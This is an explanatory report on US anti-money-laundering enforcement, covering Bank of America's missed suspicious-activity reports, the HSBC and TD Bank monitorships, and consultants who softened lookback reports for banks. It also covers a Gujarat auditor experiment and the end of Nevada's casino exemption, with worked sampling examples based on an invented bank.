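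The violations the bank admitted to FinCEN ran from at least January 2018 to July 2025 and included late and missing SARs and weak checks on accounts it held for foreign financial institutions. According to FinCEN, the bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. The 2026 settlement also requires the bank to review past transactions with an outside party and undergo independent reviews of its monitoring and customer due diligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*. The bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and was far along with the work.

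Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, used the same system and had delegated most of its BSA compliance to its parent, so the system's weaknesses also affected a firm with a different regulator. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill settled with the SEC for $7.5 million over missed SARs between April 2020 and September 2024, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

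### What a program-adequacy review could have seen

Bank of America had the visible parts of a program. It employed a compliance officer and thousands of other staff, ran custom software and filed a very large number of SARs. An examiner who sampled completed investigations would mostly have seen groups that had reached 20 points or cases that outsiders had prompted. Those files might have been in good order, but they would not have shown what happened to a group with 19 points.

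A careful adequacy review could still have found the problem. The examination manual tells examiners to ask how management chose its thresholds, and the bank had no empirical basis for choosing 20. A list of products and the rules that covered them would have revealed the gap in coverage of money orders. Examiners could also have used the bank's records to count how many investigations began with a subpoena.

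The most useful evidence was in the validation reports. An examiner who read them all would have seen the yields of 38% to 45% without running a test, but one who relied on the repeated 2023 test would have read that the system was working as intended. Examiners therefore need every test result, including those from tests the bank chose to repeat.

Examination reports are confidential, so it is difficult to say how much the OCC's examiners saw. Given the legally required reviews, they must have looked at the program several times while the line was 20 points. They had found at least one serious fault, since the 2024 order cites an earlier problem with customer due diligence. An article in the French trade magazine RSE Magazine, *Bank of America : 1,2 milliard d'amende pour gouvernance défaillante* (2026), dates the OCC's discovery of major failures to 2023 but cites no document for this.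 The OCC publicly criticized the thresholds a year after the bank had abandoned the 20-point line.

### Estimating the missing reports

A random sample can show roughly how many reports a bank is missing. Suppose 20,000 groups fall just below a bank's line. A tester picks 200 of them at random, and investigators decide that 80 warrant a SAR. The estimated yield is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual 95% margin of error is

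1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points, which puts the yield between 33% and 47%. Multiplying by 20,000 groups gives about 6,600 to 9,400 missing reports, with a central estimate of 8,000. A sample of 800 would halve the margin.

Two hundred investigations is a small amount of work for this information, since ten people could finish them in a month at the pace Bank of America assumed for its new staff.

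The estimate applies only to the groups the tester sampled from. Yields should fall as scores fall, so the tester needs a separate sample for each range of scores. The invented figures below extend the same example to lower scores.

| Points | Groups | Share that warrant a SAR | Missing SARs | Investigations per SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 to 14 | 60,000 | 10% | 6,000 | 10 |
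| 1 to 9 | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 100 |

More than half of the missing reports are below 15 points, where a test of near misses would not find them. But finding them all would require a very large staff. Investigating the first row would take about 80 people a year, and the last more than 1,500. A bank could reasonably lower its line to 15 and stop there, provided it stated the loss it was accepting.

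Small samples also give imprecise estimates at low scores. If a tester investigated 200 groups from the last row and found two that warranted a SAR, the true number of missing reports could be from about 500 to 14,000.

### Limits of the method

Below-threshold sampling finds only activity that the system scored too low. A money order that no rule covers gets no points and never enters a group, so to catch such transactions a tester would also have to sample raw transactions from products with poor coverage. One SAR can cover several groups for the same customer, so the number of groups doesn't exactly match the number of reports.

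The most serious limit is that the yield depends on an investigator's judgment, so a 40% yield does not mean that 40% of the customers were criminals. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) makes the same point about the $5 billion in late reports.

The margin of error does not cover differences in investigators' judgment. Suppose an investigator with a strict standard for suspicion would file on 60 of the 200 groups and a cautious one on 100. Their estimates would be 6,000 and 10,000 missing reports, a wider range than sampling error produces. The bank's investigators may have a reason to be strict, because a high yield means their employer must hire more people. Investigators who fear criticism from examiners have the opposite incentive.

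Testers can reduce these problems by mixing the sample with ordinary cases, so that investigators do not know which groups fell below the line. They can also give some files to two people and record how often they disagree. Comparing yields above and below the line helps too, since the same investigators' habits affect both. If groups with 25 points and 19 points produce SARs at similar rates, the line does little to separate suspicious customers from ordinary ones, however strict the investigators are.

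## Consent orders and monitors at HSBC and TD Bank

A regulator that finds a faulty AML program can criticize the bank privately, and in the worst cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges. HSBC in 2012 and TD Bank in 2024 both faced charges and had to accept a monitor, an outside person or firm that reports to the government on the repairs.

### The ladder from criticism to guilty plea

Larkfield, the invented bank, faces the mildest supervisory action. The FDIC has privately told the bank's board to correct the software error, and the matter ends if examiners confirm the repair.

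| Sanction | Who imposes it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism in a confidential examination report | The bank's regulator | Examiners confirm the repair |
| Informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding | The bank's regulator | The regulator lifts it |
| Formal agreement | The bank's regulator | The regulator terminates it |
| Consent order | The bank's regulator | The regulator terminates it |
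| Civil penalty | The bank's regulator or FinCEN | The bank pays |
| Growth limit, usually a term of an order | The bank's regulator | The regulator lifts it after repairs |
| Non-prosecution agreement | The Justice Department | The term expires and prosecutors file no charges |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | The Justice Department, which files charges in court | The department asks the court to dismiss the charges |
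| Guilty plea | The Justice Department and a court | The bank completes its sentence, but the conviction remains |

A formal agreement mostly commits a bank to future changes. In one the OCC announced in October 2025, a bank promised to adopt written policies, hire a qualified BSA officer, give that officer enough staff and change its governance, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* (2026).

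A consent order is stronger because the regulator can ask a federal court to enforce it, and it often requires the bank to review its past activity, known as a lookback. In April 2026 the OCC issued one against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The bank had greatly expanded its payment processing from 2020 and taken on more cross-border business without strengthening its controls to match. It agreed to appoint a compliance committee, write an action plan and hire a consultant to assess its program. It also agreed to a lookback by a consultant.

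Regulators and prosecutors need not take these steps in order, and several authorities can punish the same bank. The Federal Reserve and the SEC had already fined EagleBank and its parent company $22.9 million over weak controls on insider lending and outside business partners. In June 2026 the bank signed a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department over its willful failure to establish an effective AML program. Its chief executive and chief credit officer had repeatedly overruled compliance staff who wanted to close the accounts of favored customers committing check fraud. The bank paid about $9.7 million and agreed to strengthen its program, cooperate with the department and report violations for a year, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). The conduct had ended in 2021.

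### HSBC's five years on probation

In December 2012 federal prosecutors charged HSBC, an international bank based in London, with failing to maintain an effective AML program, failing to check the foreign banks for which it held accounts, and handling transactions for entities under US sanctions. HSBC accepted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors asked the court to put the case on hold for five years and promised to seek dismissal if the bank complied. Most of what the public knows about those years appears in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on whether the monitor's report should stay secret.

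The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, whom Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* identifies as chief executive of the firm Exiger. He also held a similar role under separate orders from the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. His job was to evaluate HSBC's controls and check that the bank made the repairs it had promised. He reviewed the whole program at the start and every year after that, and sent his reports to the bank and all three authorities.

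Cherkasky's initial review found problems with the reliability of HSBC's customer data, the way its affiliates shared that data, and its transaction monitoring. Poor sharing is especially dangerous in an international bank because a customer rejected by one affiliate might open an account with another that has no access to the file. He recommended common computer systems, a minimum worldwide standard for monitoring, and sharing of the information behind SARs. He also recommended that the board's pay committee have the power to cancel all or part of the most senior executives' bonuses if they failed to develop an effective program.

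His first annual follow-up, in January 2015, ran to more than a thousand pages and included separate reviews of six countries. According to the Justice Department's public summary, he found that HSBC had made progress, but too slowly in its technology and corporate culture. Some senior managers had pushed back against adverse findings by internal auditors and compliance testers. As a result, one final audit report was more favorable to the business and could have misled any examiner who relied on it. HSBC's leaders responded by moving to reassign those responsible and cut part of their bonuses, and the chief executive told senior employees to respect the auditors' independence.

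In December 2017 the department moved to dismiss the charges on the ground that HSBC had complied with the agreement.

### The fight over the monitor's report

The department's summaries were public only because John Gleeson, the federal judge who approved the agreement in 2013, had ordered quarterly progress reports. Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer from Pennsylvania, wanted to know whether the bank still had problems and asked for the monitor's full report. In January 2016 Gleeson ordered its release with parts blacked out. He considered four objections from HSBC and the government:

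- HSBC's employees might stop speaking candidly to the monitor. Gleeson allowed the removal of details that would identify them.
- Criminals might use the report as a guide to the bank's weaknesses. He allowed the removal of any passages that explained how to exploit them.
- Financial regulators might refuse to share a monitor with prosecutors in future cases. He gave this little weight.
- Foreign regulators had let the monitor see client information in confidence. He kept five of the six country reviews sealed and allowed the removal of country names from the rest.

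An appeals court reversed Gleeson in July 2017 without deciding whether the deletions were sufficient. The public has a presumptive right to see documents that a judge needs for judicial work, but the court held that Gleeson had no such work to do, because supervising a deferred prosecution agreement is the prosecutors' job. Skadden's *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2017) explains that a judge may step in only after a showing of impropriety. That is hard to show when the evidence of how an agreement is working is secret. One of the appeals judges, Rosemary Pooler, called on Congress to give courts explicit power to supervise these agreements.

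The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, then requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts reports on the examination of banks, and both sides eventually agreed that this exemption covered the monitor's report. But since 2016 an agency must also show that releasing a document would cause foreseeable harm. Rogers (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, sent the case back to the trial judge because the government had not shown such harm for every part of the report.

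The trial judge, Rudolph Contreras, read the redacted report himself and rejected some of the government's broader claims. He found that Gleeson's deletions largely protected the bank from criminals. For example, Gleeson had blacked out the name of a piece of software in a passage on its limits. Contreras also found that the government had not explained why weaknesses from 2015 would still undermine confidence in HSBC a decade later. He thought further deletions could address both concerns.

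Contreras nevertheless ruled in January 2026 that the government could withhold the whole report, because releasing any of it would damage the relationship between monitors and foreign regulators. Without those regulators' trust, a monitor might not get into a bank's foreign offices. The argument would be weaker for a monitor who worked only in the United States.

Cherkasky had told Gleeson in 2015 that a redacted version could be produced without harming his work, although he preferred secrecy and thought it would lack context. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Bank trade groups and the Chamber filed the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* in support of the government in July 2026.

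### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, fail to maintain an adequate AML program and fail to file accurate cash reports. Its US parent company pleaded guilty to related charges. TD Bank was the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

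TD deliberately excluded domestic automated clearinghouse payments (the electronic transfers used for wages and bills) and most checks from its monitoring software. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. As at Bank of America, a sample of alerts would have revealed nothing about these transactions, because the software never reviewed them.

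TD Bank's regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised problems with its monitoring over a decade, but the bank made no material changes to its monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022. Senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. Prosecutors concluded that parts of the program "appeared adequate on paper".

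Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. The largest deposited huge amounts of cash in accounts held in other people's names and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing the deposits. The law required staff to name the person making the deposits on the cash reports, but they did not. Counting the reports would not have exposed this failure, since a report might exist for each deposit but omit the name investigators most needed. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia by issuing them dozens of cards.

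TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and forfeit $452 million. The Justice Department reduced the penalty by 20% for the bank's partial cooperation and repairs to its program, but withheld full credit because the bank was slow to pass on relevant concerns during the investigation. Separate settlements with the Federal Reserve, the OCC and FinCEN brought the total to about $3 billion, according to ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3b penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement*.

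The plea agreement also requires TD to keep an independent monitor for three years. The term will run until at least October 2027, three years after the plea, unless the Justice Department ends it early.

### What a growth limit adds

White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea by a Major Financial* lists asset caps and limits on expansion among the consequences for TD. An asset cap sets a maximum size for a bank, so a bank that has reached its cap can make new loans only as existing ones are repaid or sold.

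A cap costs a bank more the longer it lasts. Suppose a regulator freezes the size of Larkfield, which has $12 billion in assets and would otherwise have grown by 8% a year and earned a profit of 1% on its assets. After one year the bank is $960 million smaller than it would have been and earns about $10 million a year less. After three years the gap is $3.1 billion and the lost profit is about $31 million a year. This growing loss gives management a reason to finish the bank's repairs, whereas a fine stays the same however long they take.

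A cap also suits a bank that has let its business outgrow its controls, as TD did, because it stops the growth until the controls catch up. But it affects people who had no part in the failures, including customers who want to borrow. It also puts less pressure on management if the regulator does not state clearly what the bank must do to have it lifted, because a bank that cannot tell when it will have done enough has less reason to hurry.

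### How a monitor differs from an examiner

The law gives examiners access to the banks they supervise, while a monitor's access comes from the settlement. HSBC had to give its monitor, Cherkasky, all the information, records, facilities and employees he reasonably requested, and prosecutors could have revived the criminal case if it had refused. In other countries he also needed the consent of local regulators, which he obtained partly by promising confidentiality.

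Examiners work for the government, while the bank hires and pays its monitor. The government therefore gets a large team of specialists without having to employ them. But a monitor may also want work from other banks, which creates a possible conflict of interest, as it does for hired consultants.

An examiner covers many banks, returns in each supervisory cycle, and can recommend an order. A monitor studies one bank for several years and recommends changes, but leaves any punishment to the government. The monitor therefore has time to investigate matters that examiners rarely reach, such as how HSBC's managers dealt with their auditors. This close scrutiny ends on a fixed date, after which ordinary examinations have to detect any relapse.

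Monitors and examiners differ less in how much the public learns about their work. Examination reports are confidential, and Contreras found that the monitor's report qualified for the same protection. The criminal settlement and the monitor's terms are usually public, so outsiders know what a monitor is supposed to check, but they seldom learn what the monitor found. The quarterly summaries in the HSBC case were an exception, and after the 2017 ruling judges have little power to demand such summaries.

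### Prosecutors step back

In 2025 the Justice Department reduced the role of criminal law in enforcing financial regulation. In an April memorandum on digital assets, the department told prosecutors to stop pursuing cases that in effect set regulatory policy. In August the acting head of the Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti, said prosecutors "are not regulators" and would not charge regulatory violations as crimes without evidence of willfulness. Under its broader plan for white-collar crime, the division still prioritized willful compliance failures that facilitate significant criminal activity, Gibson Dunn reports.

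This is a smaller change for banks than it may appear, because a criminal violation of the BSA already had to be willful. TD's conduct would probably have met the new policy's standard for prosecution too, since its own employees called it an "easy target" and some of them took part in the laundering. The policy matters more for a bank that knowingly underfunded its program but cannot be tied to a major laundering scheme, because prosecutors are now less likely to pursue such a case. Monitors like those at HSBC and TD come with criminal settlements, so fewer settlements would also mean fewer monitors.

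The bank's regulators could still issue an order, but under a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026, they would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before formally finding a program deficient.

### Do orders and monitors change conduct?

TD's case shows that private criticism can fail for years, but not how often it fails, because banks that respond to criticism rarely become public cases. The FDIC says most of its banks correct their problems without a formal order. Public orders do not guarantee results either. The OCC found Bank of America still failing to escalate suspicious activity more than a year after its 2024 consent order.

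HSBC is the best evidence here on whether monitors work, and it is mixed. The monitor found that the bank was improving, exposed interference with its audits, and prompted its leaders to act. But the interference took place while HSBC was under a deferred prosecution agreement, so the threat of prosecution did not prevent it. The Justice Department later dismissed the charges, which shows that prosecutors were satisfied with HSBC's compliance but not whether the bank was catching more laundering than in 2012.

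A single case cannot separate the monitor's effect from everything else that happened to the bank. HSBC was also under orders from American and British regulators and knew that it could face trial. A better study would compare banks that had monitors with similar banks that had only orders, using below-threshold sampling to measure what each bank missed before and after the monitor or order began. Researchers would need sampling results from many banks, which the banks and their regulators keep confidential.

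The case against monitors is that the money could pay for detection instead. If a monitor costs a bank $20 million a year, the same money would employ 200 investigators at $100,000 each. At the pace Bank of America expected of its new staff, they could complete about 50,000 investigations a year. Hiring them may well be the better use of the money for a bank that already wants to repair its program.

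TD's history is the strongest evidence against this argument. Its managers had the money and years of warnings from regulators and auditors, but chose to keep the budget flat. A monitor makes most sense at a bank like TD, where the government cannot trust managers to hire investigators with the money a monitor would cost. Regulators could reduce the cost at other banks by ordering them to hire investigators and testing the investigators' findings.

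## Consultants hired by banks to review their own past transactions

A lookback ordered by a regulator can require thousands of investigations, far more than an examination team could do itself, so the bank hires a consulting firm to do them. The bank chooses and pays the people who search for its own violations. Between 2013 and 2015, New York's bank regulator settled with three consulting firms that it accused of deferring to the banks they were reviewing.

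### How a lookback works

The OCC's 2024 order against Bank of America required two lookbacks, one for the bank's monitoring system and one for checks, money orders and similar instruments. OCC set out the same procedure for both:

1. The bank proposes a consultant. It sends the OCC the firm's qualifications, the draft contract and its own assessment of the firm's independence.
2. The bank proposes the scope, timeline and methods of the review.
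3. The OCC's examiner in charge confirms in writing that there is no objection, and only then does the bank sign the contract.
4. The consultant reviews the past activity. Bank managers must promptly provide any information it requests.
5. The consultant sends its report, including any drafts it gives the bank, directly to the examiner. It also repeats for the examiner any presentation it makes to the bank.
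6. The final report lists the SARs that the bank should file or correct and the customers who need further investigation.
7. The OCC can widen the scope and require another round.

The bank still decides whether to file each SAR, but the report must list every recommendation the bank rejected and why. A consultant first had to test whether the bank's repairs to its monitoring system had worked, and the lookback had to use those findings. Otherwise the lookback might have used faulty settings and missed the same customers again.

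The results of a lookback depend heavily on how the consultant chooses what to review. Suppose the FDIC orders one at Larkfield, the invented bank, covering 14 months of money transmitters' transfers, 60,000 in all, that never reached the bank's software. The consultant runs them through the repaired software, which produces alerts on 2,400, and investigates every alert. It must then decide how many of the other 57,600 transfers to sample.

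If 0.5% of those transfers are suspicious, Larkfield has missed another 288. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

(1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 0.78,

or 78%. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to 22%. A consultant who wanted to please Larkfield could propose the smaller sample and then report, truthfully, that it had found nothing. The examiner's best opportunity to prevent this is in reviewing the scope before the work begins.

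### Why a consultant might go easy on the bank

Each missed report that a consultant finds is evidence against its client, which also decides whether to hire the firm again. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015), Promontory earned $54.5 million from reviewing past payments at Standard Chartered, a bank based in London. It earned $12.4 million more from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. During the review, one of its senior analysts wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank.

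A large accounting firm that also does other work for the bank may have even more at stake in a lookback, because an unwelcome finding could put much more than the lookback fee at risk. Fortune (2014) reported that Bank of America paid its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), $104.2 million in one year. About $7 million of that was for "audit-related" work, a category that included compliance matters and reviews of controls.

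### Three settlements in New York

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) decides whether consultants can see confidential supervisory information about the banks it regulates. A consultant without that access can do little regulatory work for those banks, which gives DFS power over consulting firms it does not supervise.

| Consultant | Client | Payment to New York | Limit on new work | Change to the report |
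|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Financial Advisory Services (2013) | Standard Chartered | $10 million | One year | Cut part of its draft after the bank objected |
| PwC's regulatory advisory unit (2014) | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | $25 million | Two years | Replaced a warning about its method with an assurance |
| Promontory (2015) | Standard Chartered | $15 million | Six months | Softened wording and left out unfavorable data |

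Deloitte worked for Standard Chartered's New York branch in 2004 and 2005. Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year* lists misconduct, violations of law and a lack of autonomy among New York's complaints. Deloitte's cut to its draft was one problem. It had also shared other banks' confidential information with Standard Chartered, according to the Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013). Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money.

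PwC's case involved a more serious change to the findings. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, a large Japanese bank, hired the firm in 2007 to find and count payments involving countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan. Compliance Week reports that in the eleventh month of the twelve-month engagement, PwC's team learned that the bank's staff had been falsifying information in wire transfers. The bank had a written policy of removing references to sanctioned countries from payment messages, so a search for "Iran" would miss any payment from which someone had deleted the word.

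According to Posner (2014), a lawyer summarizing the settlement, PwC wrote in its draft that it would have used a different approach had it known of the policy, and would have recommended a forensic review of the transfers at the start. PwC removed the passage at the bank's request and inserted language, largely dictated by the bank's lawyer, that the policy would not have affected the completeness of the data. One of PwC's group leaders had also suggested in emails that the firm avoid further analysis that might reveal wrongdoing.

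At the time of the report, the bank was under a regulatory order that it had to resolve before it could make acquisitions in the United States. Regulators lifted the order in late 2008, which allowed the bank to invest $9 billion in Morgan Stanley during the financial crisis. Nobody can know whether regulators would have decided differently if the report had not been altered. Posner also cautions that the settlement presents only one side and contains little about whether PwC had reasons for its position.

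The bank paid far more than its consultant. It settled with New York for $250 million in June 2013, before the changes to the report became public. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited* (2017) records a further fine of $315 million in November 2014 for pressuring the consultant. The British regulator then fined two companies in the group a total of £26.8 million for failing to be open with it about the New York action. PwC's suspension did not affect most of its business, and Fortune noted that the firm could still help banks with the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

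### How Promontory's report changed

The Promontory case is the most detailed example of how a client can influence a review, because DFS published the emails. In 2010 Standard Chartered told regulators that it had engaged in conduct related to evading US sanctions. Its lawyers hired Promontory to identify the payments, and DFS relied partly on that work when it settled with the bank for $340 million in 2012.

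Some changes made the bank's conduct sound more innocent. In an early draft, the stated purpose of one review was to find out whether staff had processed Iranian payments in a way that might hide information or evade screening. In the final version, it was to find out whether staff had treated those payments differently from others. A senior analyst also wrote that a table of "missed terms" needed a more "sterile" title. The original title covered both payments that the bank's filter failed to catch and payments that it caught but the bank processed anyway.

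Other changes removed information that would have prompted questions. The bank asked Promontory to take out a slide, or at least the names of the branches on it, because American authorities might ask about those branches. Promontory removed the names and the figures on each branch's dollar payments. It also included timelines for the Jersey office, where potential violations were falling, but left out those for Dubai. Promontory's lawyers later confirmed that potential violations in Dubai had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004.

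Promontory removed the term "potential violations" from the reports at the request of the bank's lawyers. The lawyers argued that it was too close to a legal term used by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, and that a consultant should not make legal judgments. Their argument is reasonable, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they themselves told OFAC in October 2011 that Promontory had worked to identify potential violations.

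Promontory was also helping the bank's lawyers argue that some payments were not violations. Its analysts discussed "big wins" from payments they might be able to drop from the count. When DFS asked about this, a senior analyst testified that he had meant a win for OFAC and American sanctions policy.

Promontory denied wrongdoing. It had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it argued that a two-year investigation had found "no substantive errors" and had taken a handful of emails out of context, according to the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists. Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* treated the case as overreach by a regulator objecting to a few changed words.

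DFS had stronger evidence about how the report presented its findings than about errors in the count. It identified two payments that Promontory knew it had wrongly left out and never disclosed, and it raised concerns that the method had excluded some trade transactions. It did not show that the total was badly wrong. But presentation matters a great deal because a regulator uses such a report to decide what to investigate next. Removing the branch names helped the bank even if every remaining number was correct.

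DFS first barred Promontory from access to confidential supervisory information until further notice. Promontory said it would sue, but within weeks the two sides agreed on the $15 million payment and the six-month limit. Promontory acknowledged that in certain instances it had not met DFS's current requirements for consultants. The payment was about 22% of what Promontory had earned from Standard Chartered.

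### Rules for consultants

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) tried to turn its settlements into general rules. Deloitte agreed to work with DFS on practices intended to become the standard for consultants in the state, according to Arab News' *Regulators fine $ 10 m to Deloitte for misconduct* (2013). DFS's *Agreement* with Promontory requires the firm to document any change it makes to a report at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyer.

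This record would have exposed the missing branch names, but it would not capture changes a consultant makes on its own because it expects its client to object. Promontory's analyst proposed the "sterile" title without being asked, and another email predicted that the bank would resist the Dubai timelines.

The OCC took a different approach in *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (November 2013), which tells banks what to check before they propose a consultant. A bank must disclose all the work the firm has done for it in at least the previous three years. The OCC considers how much of the firm's revenue comes from the bank, and it disqualifies a firm that has already reviewed the same transactions or assessed the policies at issue. Other past work does not automatically rule a firm out, because a complex case may have few qualified candidates.

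The contract must also let OCC examiners see drafts and working papers, speak to the consultant privately and have the bank terminate the contract. The bank and consultant must immediately tell the OCC about any material disagreement they cannot resolve. This requirement would have done little at Standard Chartered, where Promontory usually gave way to the bank. The guidance also lets a consultant consider the bank's views as long as it reaches its own conclusions, so a consultant can accept a milder title and still believe its conclusions are its own.

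The New York cases cannot show whether these rules work, because the conduct took place between 2004 and 2011. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks' Use* (2017) evaluated how the OCC supervised banks that used consultants, not whether the consultants' work was accurate. Testing their accuracy would require investigating some of the same transactions again.

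These rules add checks on consultants but leave banks to hire them. The 2026 actions against Community Federal Savings Bank and Bank of America still relied on outside reviewers.

### A trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested what happens when a regulator changes the commercial relationship between auditors and the companies they audit. Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

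The system already had safeguards similar to those for bank consultants. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors claimed that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

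Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They randomly selected half the plants in each of two industrial regions for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
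- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not which plants the agency would visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agency also measured pollution at a random sample of them, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

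Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report false compliance, a fall of 80%. Relative to the back-checks, their readings were also 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those of auditors under the old system.

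An independent survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations among plants in the new system, compared with the others. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. Duflo and colleagues therefore doubt that a different selection of auditors explains the result. But they introduced the four parts of the new system together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments had some effect of their own. The researchers also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

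### What would carry over to bank lookbacks

The comparison of the same auditors under two systems is the most useful result for bank regulators, because it suggests that a suspension or a code of conduct will have a limited effect if a consultant returns to the same kind of contract.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. A regulator could bill the bank and pay the consultant, so the bank would cover the fee without controlling it. A flat fee would work badly because nobody knows at the start how many transactions will need investigation, and the consultant would profit by doing less work. Paying per file reviewed would suit a lookback better, although the regulator would need to watch for consultants reviewing more files than necessary.

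Random assignment is harder because large banks need firms with hundreds of trained investigators, and many of those firms already work for them or want to. Assigning PwC to review a bank it audits would not remove the conflict of interest. A regulator would have to exclude firms with substantial business at the bank and bar the chosen firm from taking new work there for several years. That could leave very few firms to draw from.

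The effect on pollution may not carry over either. A plant can install better equipment while audits continue, but a lookback covers transactions that are already complete. Accurate lookbacks would change a bank's behavior only if the bank expected another lookback and feared the penalty.

Back-checks could work well in sanctions reviews, where the main question is often factual, such as whether a payment involved an Iranian bank. They would be less conclusive for SARs, which depend more on judgment. At Larkfield, a second firm could investigate a random 480 of the 2,400 alerts without seeing the consultant's decisions. At the pace Bank of America expected of its new staff, that would take two people about a year.

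The regulator could then check which way the disagreements went. If the consultant cleared 30 customers whom the second firm would have reported, and reported 30 whom the second firm would have cleared, the judgments were probably just difficult. If the figures were 55 and 5, the consultant was probably being lenient with the bank.

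## Casinos and money transmitters, examined by the tax agency

Banks already had federal examiners when Congress passed the BSA, so the Treasury could add anti-money-laundering checks to existing visits. Casinos and money transmitters had no federal supervisor. The Treasury assigned them to the IRS, whose examiners can tell a business about its violations but cannot fine it.

### The end of Nevada's exemption

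A casino can make dirty cash look like winnings. A launderer buys $9,000 of chips, plays a few hands, returns most of the chips and leaves with a casino check. The BSA's rules on reporting large cash transactions applied to casinos by 1985. That year, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Patriot Act alters landscape*, the Treasury exempted Nevada's casinos, provided the state's own system met the BSA's requirements.

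Nevada's casinos reported under a state rule, Regulation 6A, which covered casinos with more than $10 million a year in gross gaming revenue and more than $2 million in winnings from table games (FinCEN, 2006). The head of the state's gaming regulators could also require reports from casinos with as little as $1 million in revenue.

The exemption became harder to defend as federal duties grew. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2002) required casinos and card clubs to file SARs and changed the requirements for their compliance programs. Nevada asked the Treasury to extend the exemption to suspicious activity. The Treasury refused, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *U.S. Department of Treasury's Denial of Request to Expand Nevada's Exemption* (2003) informed the state's casinos. Two rules on reporting cash are easy to compare, but it would have been harder to show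 that Nevada's casinos applied the federal standard of suspicion.

FinCEN began reviewing Nevada's rules in May 2003. The state repealed Regulation 6A in September 2006, effective June 30, 2007, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Repeal of NGC Regulation 6A and Impending Termination of Nevada's Exemption* (2006). To prepare the casinos, FinCEN and the IRS held eight days of briefings in Las Vegas and Carson City on the federal rules and the examination process.

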